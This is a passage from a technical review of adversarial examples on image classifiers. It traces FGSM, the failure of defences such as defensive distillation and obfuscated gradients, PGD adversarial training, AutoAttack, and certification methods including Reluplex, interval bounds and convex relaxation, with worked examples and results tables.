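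The gap is smaller when the weights are unequal. It equals the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the length of the weight vector, and it ranges from 1, when only one input matters, to √d. In the three-pixel classifier from the first section, it is 5/3, or about 1.67, just below √3. For perturbations measured in ℓ2, the gap is √d whatever the weights, if the random perturbation is equally likely to point in any direction.

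The worst-case change in the output grows with the number of inputs only if the weights don't shrink to compensate. If a training method halved every weight each time the number of inputs doubled, εmd would stay constant, but a chosen change to the inputs would still shift the output √d times as much as a random one.

### The same formula as a certificate

The calculation that produces the attack also limits every other attack. As with the three-pixel picture, the safe ℓ∞ radius is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72. The image keeps its label as long as

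0.5 − 30.72ε > 0, that is, ε < 0.5/30.72 ≈ 0.0163.

No adversarial example exists below this radius of 0.0163, and the attack succeeds just above it. In steps of 1/255, the image is safe at 4/255, where the worst possible score is +0.018, and fails at 5/255, where it is −0.10. The certificate is exact, so the upper and lower bounds on the robustness radius coincide. However, if some pixels are already fully black or white, an attacker can't move them all the way. The certificate would still be valid, but the true safe radius may be larger than 0.0163.

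Goodfellow and colleagues applied the attack to a linear classifier (logistic regression) trained to distinguish 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They point out that the attack is exact for this model, since no other perturbation in the ℓ∞ box increases the loss more. The true robust accuracy over that box was therefore 1%.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector, but close to a given input its gradient plays the same role. The fast gradient sign method uses

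η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss that training minimises, θ the network's parameters and y the correct label. The method uses only the signs of the loss's gradient, ∇ₓ J, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one gradient calculation instead of the long series that L-BFGS needs. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image, the method changed the label given to a photograph of a panda by GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network.

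The results below include maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
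| RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Goodfellow and colleagues justify the large ε for MNIST by noting that its pixels are almost all black or white, and that people can still read the altered digits. They rescaled the CIFAR-10 images, so their ε of 0.1 isn't comparable with the 8/255 used elsewhere.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes RBF networks as resistant, which is generous, because the network it tested still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, though with very low confidence. Low confidence on errors helps a system that can refuse to answer when it is unsure, but it doesn't improve robust accuracy, which counts only whether the label is correct.

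### Where the explanation predicts well

Goodfellow and colleagues took an image of a 4 and varied ε over a wide range. The network's ten scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over long stretches. If adversarial examples sat in tiny pockets, moving a little further along the same line should have restored the right label. Random noise can still fail when wrong labels cover large regions, as the worked example shows. Inputs labelled B fill half of the classifier's input space, yet random changes of 8/255 to the original image almost never reach them. Once the attack has brought the score to −0.46, random changes of the same size almost never restore the original label. Szegedy and colleagues correctly described such inputs as improbable near an image, but this does not mean that they are scattered like the rational numbers, as they inferred.

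The linear explanation also makes more sense of transfer, because a perturbation needs only to point roughly along the gradient and be large enough. Networks that learn similar weights from similar data will then share harmful directions and often make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with examples made for a deep maxout network. When a linear softmax classifier also got an example wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network. They concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but doesn't explain all of it.

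The √d gap also implies that training on random noise should do little to make a network robust. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. The networks' error under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, close to the 89.4% without noise. Training on adversarial examples lowered the error considerably.

Averaging several networks helped little, as expected if they share harmful directions. An ensemble of twelve had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used the whole ensemble's gradient, and 87.9% when it used a single member's gradient.

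Theory also provides some support. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) predicted that a linear classifier with more parameters relative to its training data would make more errors under attack. A nonlinear network with one hidden layer of 256 units followed the same trend on the same artificial data. This network is far simpler than a large image network, but the result shows that at least one conclusion about linear classifiers can also hold for a nonlinear one.

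### Two thousand random changes against one chosen change

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared chosen and random perturbations. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and a set of German traffic signs into pairs of classes and trained a separate network on each pair. For each image, they used the gradient to choose a direction and found the shortest step along it that changed the label. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was two, five or ten times the length of that step, and counted the image as flipped if any of them changed its label. They ran a similar test on ready-made ImageNet networks with all 1,000 classes.

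The table gives their results for test images. The last three columns cover only images that the attack had flipped.

| Data | Inputs | Flipped by the attack | By noise, 2× radius | By noise, 5× | By noise, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
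| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

When random steps were twice as long as the chosen step, 2,000 tries caused almost no misclassifications. Random steps ten times as long still failed to flip 97.5% of the vulnerable ImageNet photographs. *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (Sutton, 2024) reports an extreme case from a network that told cats from aeroplanes with 99.9% accuracy. Random changes of up to 1.6 per pixel, more than the whole range from black to white, flipped the network's classification of one cat photograph in only 83 of 2,000 tries.

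Sutton and colleagues also proved a bound for the simplest case. If a flat boundary lies at distance a from the image and the noise comes from a ball of radius b, the chance that one random perturbation crosses the boundary is at most

½(1 − a²/b²)^(d/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball whose radius is twice the distance to the boundary, this is about 10⁻¹⁹². *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) showed that nonlinear classifiers also withstand random noise if their boundaries don't curve too much.

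The result depends on some distance between typical images and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues analysed an artificial problem in which two classes touch along a flat face. In that problem, the share of random perturbations that change a label stays above a fixed level however many inputs there are. A gap between the classes makes the classifier safe against very small changes, but it also causes tests with random noise to miss somewhat larger harmful ones.

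### What the explanation leaves out

The flat-boundary bound doesn't fit the measurements at larger radii. For CIFAR-10, at ten times the attack's distance, it allows at most about one image in 5,000 to flip within 2,000 random tries, but two in five did. The networks' boundaries may bend towards the images, or the attack may have overestimated the distances, since it searched along only one direction per image. If the boundary were half as far away as the attack found, even a flat one would produce flips for nearly every image at that noise level. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does confirm that chosen changes are far more efficient than random ones.

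*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested linearity more directly. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into pieces and is exactly linear on each. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line passes from one piece into the next, and applied it to the line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign counterpart.

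The line from the original image to the adversarial example crossed many linear pieces, whereas both ends would lie on the same piece if the linear explanation held literally. On one of the two datasets, this line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. The gradient at the original image also differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average.

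They conclude that the explanation's basic assumption is false. But, as they acknowledge, the explanation only needs the gradient to stay roughly constant, so the 250% figure is the more damaging result. Even that isn't decisive, because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient and works if the score falls overall. A relative error can also be very large where the gradient is close to zero. Their measurements rule out a single straight slope from the image to the adversarial example, but they don't explain why a step that assumes one succeeds so often.

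The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives the method's error rate on ImageNet as 63–69% for values of ε from 2 to 32 on a 0–255 pixel scale. A perturbation sixteen times as large would change a linear classifier's score sixteen times as much and flip many more images. The nearly constant rate suggests that a long straight step soon leaves the region where the original gradient accurately predicts changes in the score.

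Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks were more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. The worked example suggests how this can be consistent with the claim that networks fail because they are too linear. If the weights were 0.001 instead of 0.01 and the score were still +0.5, the classifier would be just as linear, but the safe radius would be 0.163 instead of 0.0163. The radius depends on how steep the slope is compared with the score. A deep network can be level near the training images and still give different answers elsewhere if it bends in between. Goodfellow and colleagues' objection to purely linear models was that they can't do this.

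Researchers still associate linearity with both robustness and vulnerability. *SORA* (2026) describes a penalty, proposed by Rocamora and colleagues in 2024, that helps adversarial training by making a network more linear near its training images. The method picks two random points near an image and a third on the line between them, then penalises the network if the loss at the third point differs from a linear interpolation of the losses at the other two. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) treats a large drop in accuracy under the fast gradient sign method as a sign of linearity. A network that is linear around its images but slopes gently would lose little accuracy under the attack, so this proxy would wrongly classify it as nonlinear.

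## 2014 to 2020: defences that failed, and the case for proof

The attacks on image networks in 2013 and 2014 followed the gradient towards the decision boundary. A designer can stop such an attack by moving the boundary further from the inputs, which removes the adversarial examples close to them. Making the gradient unusable also stops the attack, but the adversarial examples remain. Both defences do equally well in tests against known attacks, so these tests misled one group of designers after another.

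### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed one of the first defences that seemed to work. It adapts distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the probabilities that a large one assigns to each class. A network computes these probabilities from its scores z with the softmax function, here with an added temperature T:

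pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. In defensive distillation, both networks have the same size:

1. Train a teacher network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities it assigns to each training image, for example 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
3. Train a new network on those probabilities at the same temperature.
4. Use the new network at T = 1.

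Papernot and colleagues expected defensive distillation to produce a smoother network, whose output reacts less to small changes in the input. The success rate of an attack that alters a few pixels at a time fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They attributed the drop to the network's gradients, which had shrunk by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

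In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the tiny gradients came from the size of the scores. During training, the temperature divides the new network's scores by 100, so the network learns scores about 100 times larger. The scores stay that large when the temperature drops to 1. The absolute values of a network's ten scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with it.

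The three-pixel classifier from the first section shows why large scores stop an attack. It scores the picture 2.8 for A and 2.5 for B, so the softmax gives B a probability of 43%, and changing any pixel changes that probability noticeably. If both scores were 1,000 times larger, B's probability would be below 10⁻¹³⁰. A computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds that to zero, so the gradient of the loss is also zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But scaling the scores doesn't move the boundary, so the safe ℓ∞ radius is still 0.06.

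Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T before applying the softmax and made two smaller changes to the attack. With these changes, the attack made the classifier label 96.4% of MNIST images as a chosen wrong digit, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Dividing the scores did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they could not explain why.

Carlini and Wagner then built three stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). These succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried, whether or not the network had been distilled. When the attacks aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, distillation raised the average ℓ2 length of the change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the length nearly doubled, but a change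 of 0.60 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values still moves each by less than three of the 255 brightness steps.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found similar failures in most of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined the nine that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", which means their design made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the perturbation limits that the designers had set. The count is slightly unfair to one paper, which proposed a way of detecting adversarial examples and did not present it as a defence.

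Some of the defences made the gradient useless to attackers by adding an operation with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of bits, such as 1111110000 for 0.66. Every brightness above 0.6 and up to 0.7 gets the same row, so the gradient is zero except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. Against defences that clean up an image before classifying it, computing the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing was enough, because the cleaned image resembles the original.

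Other defences added randomness, for example by randomly resizing and padding each image. The gradient for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. A few defences passed the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or became enormous. For ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, the table compares the accuracy the designers measured with the accuracy Athalye and colleagues measured.

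| Defence | What spoiled the gradient | Data | Designers' test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Jumps between codes | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | Jumps between codes | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans up images | A long chain of computations | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

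Some of the original results contained warning signs. Adversarial examples made on a different network had lowered the strongest thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the network had left it at 80%. An attacker with full access could have used those examples too, so 80% could not have been the worst case. Athalye and colleagues list other signs, such as a single gradient step doing more damage than many steps. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, so one that sometimes fails is faulty.

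### Adaptive attacks

These results persuaded designers to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which are built for a finished defence with full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences tested against such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen recent defences they selected from major conferences, although nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation.

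The thirteen defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. The results do include every defence that was chosen, and most were no more robust than an undefended network.

The defences' designers had often tested them with an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss that didn't track the attack's success, so even maximising it perfectly could miss an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks and needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. They therefore argue that people must tailor each attack to the defence and cannot automate this.

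One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, hid the gradient on purpose. It keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the scores jump and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient nearby. This obstructs attacks that follow the gradient, but it does not stop the classifier from mislabelling a nearby image.

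### Adversarial training

Of the nine defences from ICLR 2018, two did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and both trained networks on adversarial examples. The stronger came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their starting point was a statement of what a robust network should achieve:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

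Here S is the perturbation set and L is the training loss, written J in the previous section. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the most damaging change to each image. In the outer minimum, the designer chooses parameters that keep the loss low after that change.

They approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). Like the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues, PGD repeatedly steps along the gradient and returns to the perturbation set whenever it leaves, but it starts from a random point in the set instead of the original image. For an ℓ∞ radius ε and a step size α, each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, as in the fast gradient sign method. PGD then clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The search ends after a fixed number of steps.

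The attack on the three-pixel picture uses ε = 0.07, α = 0.03 and a random starting change of (0.02, −0.01, 0.04). The margin of A over B starts at 0.43 and falls to 0.28, 0.13, −0.01 and −0.05 over four steps. The last value is the true minimum for this box, because the classifier is linear and the attack has reached the worst corner.

During training, the method runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the parameters using the altered versions. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this update if PGD finds an exact maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on the altered images still fell steadily. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on examples from the fast gradient sign method. At large radii, these networks learned to classify those examples correctly but remained defenceless against PGD.

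| Data | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack in the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |

These were unusually high figures for 2017, but the training that produced them lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the same network reached 95.2% with ordinary training. The MNIST result also depended on the strength of the attack. Accuracy was 93.2% against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps each.

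### Why an approximate maximum gives no guarantee

Mądry and colleagues write that a small adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed attack will fool the network. This is true of the exact inner maximum, which nobody computed. PGD returns the loss at one point in the perturbation set, and the loss may be higher at another, so training reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out. That bound can fall while the worst-case loss stays high. Even an exact maximum for every training image wouldn't cover the new images the network classifies in use.

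Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the gap was small. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They accepted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. If only one starting point in a million led to such a point, 100,000 random starts would miss it about nine times out of ten.

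### AutoAttack

By 2020, designers were testing defences with different attacks, step sizes and numbers of steps, so their figures were hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which standardised the choice of attacks, their settings and the scoring. An image counts as robust only if all four of these attacks fail:

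- PGD with an automatic step size and the usual cross-entropy loss
- the same method with a new loss, aimed at nine different wrong labels
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients

The new loss addresses the problem that defensive distillation had exposed. It divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall, then reverses the sign. For scores of 2.8, 2.5 and 1.3, where the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −0.3/1.5 = −0.2. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.2, so inflated scores no longer make the gradient vanish.

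Croce and Hein re-tested 49 networks without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy against PGD with the usual loss, but 0% with the new loss. On k-winners-take-all, whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.3%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.4%.

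Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Because the test is fixed, a designer who adjusts a defence until AutoAttack fails is again testing only against a known attack. AutoAttack has nonetheless become the standard. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank defences, and listed more than 120 networks according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

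The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 comparison kept 59.5% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. By mid-2026, the top-ranked entry on RobustBench was a larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *VanillaBench* (2026) charts robust networks with accuracies under AutoAttack from 27% to 64% at the same radius. In its direct comparisons between robust and ordinary networks of the same design, the robust network's clean accuracy was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower.

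### The argument for proof

Athalye and colleagues describe an asymmetry between the two sides. An attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that none exists. The case for certificates builds on this:

1. An attack examines only some of the perturbations in the set, so its failure doesn't show that the others are harmless.
2. Attackers can invent searches that the designer never tried, and between 2016 and 2020 they did so again and again.
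3. A proof about the whole set holds against every search, including those that nobody has invented yet.

A guarantee of robustness therefore requires a proof, no matter how many attacks have failed. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) presents certification as a way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders.

Adversarial training has held up for years without a proof. Athalye and colleagues could not lower its claimed accuracy. AutoAttack later measured accuracy under attack at 44.0% for a released version of the CIFAR-10 network and 88.5% for the MNIST one, about three points and one point below the figures reported earlier. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors of adversarial examples, but still calls adversarial training "empirically robust".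 It adds that the method scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other threat models.

This record doesn't refute the argument, which concerns what tests can guarantee. Brau and colleagues observe that a network can be hard to fool even if it offers no way to prove it. But the record counts against the stronger claim, sometimes drawn from the failures, that every defence without a proof will eventually collapse. Skilled attackers had strong reasons to break adversarial training, yet in three years they reduced its accuracy by only a few points, so a sudden collapse in the accuracy of the same networks at the same radius is unlikely.

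However, the evidence transfers poorly to new designs. The thermometer network also had adversarial training, but its designers trained it against a weak attack, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in several defences that added adversarial training to a new idea. Each new combination must undergo its own years of attack before anyone can trust it to the same degree, whereas a certificate is valid as soon as it is computed.

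In 2020, a user who wanted proven protection against unknown attacks had to accept a much less accurate classifier. Croce and Hein judged that defences with proofs could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large radii. Users who wanted the highest accuracy against known attacks therefore had good reason to choose adversarial training.

On MNIST, researchers no longer had to choose between high measured robustness and a strong guarantee. The most robust network in Croce and Hein's comparison had been trained for certification. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, it kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, over five points more than the network of Mądry and colleagues, and a verifier had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. No attack within that radius could therefore lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.64 points.

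## 2017 to 2019: the first certificates

Certifying a label means proving that the margin stays above zero everywhere in the perturbation set. A formula can do this exactly for a linear classifier, but a network of ReLU units is only piecewise linear. A unit is active when its input is positive; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. As an attacker changes the image, units can switch state, which changes the network's slope.

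A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to verify by hand:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- score = 2h₁ − h₂

A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B, so the score is the margin of A over B.

### Splitting into cases: Reluplex

The input (0.5, 0.5) has a score of −1, so its label is B. Suppose an attacker can change each value by up to 0.2, so that x₁ and x₂ both range from 0.3 to 0.7. The sum x₁ + x₂ is then at least 0.6, and the second unit is always active. The difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so the first unit could be in either state. A complete verifier can treat the two states as separate cases:

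- If the first unit is active, the score is x₁ − 3x₂, which is at most 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.
- If it is inactive, the score is −(x₁ + x₂), which is at most −0.6.

The score is negative in both cases, so the label stays B. Within each case everything is linear, so linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, can find the highest score. But a network with n undecided units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

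Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, postponed the splitting for as long as possible. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear programs. It stores each ReLU unit as two variables, one for the unit's input and one for its output, and lets the two disagree for a while. To find out whether a harmful input exists, it works as follows:

1. If a variable lies outside its permitted range, move it back inside.
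2. If a unit's output doesn't match its input, change one of them so that it does.
3. If the same unit has needed five such corrections, split the problem into an active and an inactive case.
4. Use the equations to narrow the range of each variable, which may show that other units can only be in one state.

The search ends when it finds a harmful input or reaches a contradiction in every case. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the state of all the others.

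They also proved that the problem is NP-complete by turning 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one is true and 0 if none is. The sum of these expressions over n conditions reaches n only if all the conditions hold. A fast way to decide whether a network's output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

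One step of the published proof fails. A network's input can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction needs an extra part that restricts it to exactly 0 or 1, but the expression that Katz and colleagues chose for this also allows 0.5. A simple fix is to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero, which for inputs in this range is true only at 0 and 1.

### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, large enough to be a concern on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers proposed replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories: a weak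 or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every possible input because the inputs are continuous.

Most of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked were rules of safe behaviour. For 42 networks, they proved two rules that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving the first took about eight hours. Proving another rule took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the check exceeded the time limit on the other four. Reluplex also found an input for which a network's output differed from the lookup table. This confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

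For one network, they also tested robustness around five arbitrary inputs. Results for three of them show how the time depends on the ℓ∞ radius:

| Input | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | safe, 57 s | safe, 609 s | flipped, 24 s | flipped, 239 s | flipped, 135 s |
| Point 3 | safe, 1 s | safe, 53 s | safe, 99 s | safe, 436 s | safe, 863 s |
| Point 5 | safe, 6 s | safe, 221 s | safe, 1,331 s | safe, 4,344 s | safe, 14,560 s |

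For point 1, the robustness radius therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05. Proofs took longer as the radius grew, probably because a larger box leaves more units undecided. For point 5 at radius 0.1, Reluplex took four hours to answer one question about a network with five inputs.

Reluplex was still a large advance. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. The commercial solver Gurobi solved three of eight simple problems about the aircraft networks within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network, but this worked only for small networks.

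### Intervals

A cheaper kind of proof gives up on exact answers. Interval propagation starts with the range of each input and works out a range for every unit, layer by layer, without splitting into cases. The toy network gives the input (1, 0) a score of 1, and therefore label A. For two ℓ∞ radii, the calculation runs as follows:

| | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
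| x₂ | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| h₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| h₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Lowest score from intervals | 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2 |
| True lowest score | 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 |

At radius 0.1, the interval bound is positive, so the point is certified. At radius 0.2, the bound is negative, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the label is safe. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.8, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.2, and no input can have both values.

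For any radius ε below 0.5, both units stay active. The interval bound is 1 − 6ε, while the true lowest score is 1 − 4ε. Intervals can therefore certify the point up to a radius of 1/6, about 0.167, although the label is safe up to 0.25. In a deep network, each layer adds to the error of the ones before it, so the final range can become too wide to prove anything.

### Convex relaxation

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) kept the equations that connect the units to the inputs and relaxed only the undecided units. Suppose a unit's input z lies between −1 and 3. Its true output follows a bent line, which stays at 0 until z = 0 and then rises to 3. The relaxation also allows every output between this bent line and the straight line that joins its two ends. At z = 0, where the true output is 0, it allows any output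 up to 0.75.

The allowed outputs now form a convex set, and a linear program can find the lowest margin over it. The set contains every output that an allowed perturbation could produce, so if the lowest margin is positive, no such perturbation can change the label. The relaxation is exact for units that stay active or stay inactive under every allowed perturbation. Both units of the toy network stay active within 0.2 of (1, 0), so the method finds the true lowest score of 0.2 and certifies the point, which interval bounds could not do.

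Solving a separate linear program for each image and each wrong class would take far too long, so Wong and Kolter used the dual, a companion problem that every linear program has. Any permitted solution to the dual, even one that isn't the best, gives a valid lower bound on the margin. They obtained a reasonably good solution with one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. Finding the range of each unit takes the most computation, because it requires one pass for every input value and another for every undecided unit.

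*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) bounded the network's slope instead. The margin can fall by at most ε times the largest sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries anywhere in the ℓ∞ box. In the toy network, this sum is 4 if both units are active, 4 if only the first is, and 2 if only the second is. The score near (1, 0) is therefore at least 1 − 4ε, and this bound happens to be exact.

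The network that Raghunathan and colleagues used had 500 hidden units, which give too many combinations to list. They replaced the search with a semidefinite program (SDP), an optimisation problem over matrices that computers can solve efficiently. Its answer is never lower than the true maximum, so the certificate remains valid. The same certificate works for every image because it depends only on the network's weights, but it has to be computed for each of the 45 pairs of digits, which took about eight hours. The method applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

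### Training a network to be provable

Both bounds were almost useless on networks that had not been trained for them. An adversarially trained network tested by Raghunathan and colleagues misclassified 11% of MNIST digits under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, but their proven upper bound on its error rate was far higher.

Both groups therefore made the bound part of the training. Exact verification could take hours per image, which was too slow because training needs bounds for many images at every step. The relaxations were fast enough. Unlike adversarial training, training on such a bound lowers a value that the worst-case loss can't exceed. If the bound is loose for some weights, it overstates the worst-case loss, and training steers the network away from those weights.

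Wong and Kolter compared ordinary training with training on their bound. The last column gives the largest error rate that any attack within the radius could cause.

| Data | ℓ∞ radius | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | On the bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
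| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | On the bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.01 | On the bound | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

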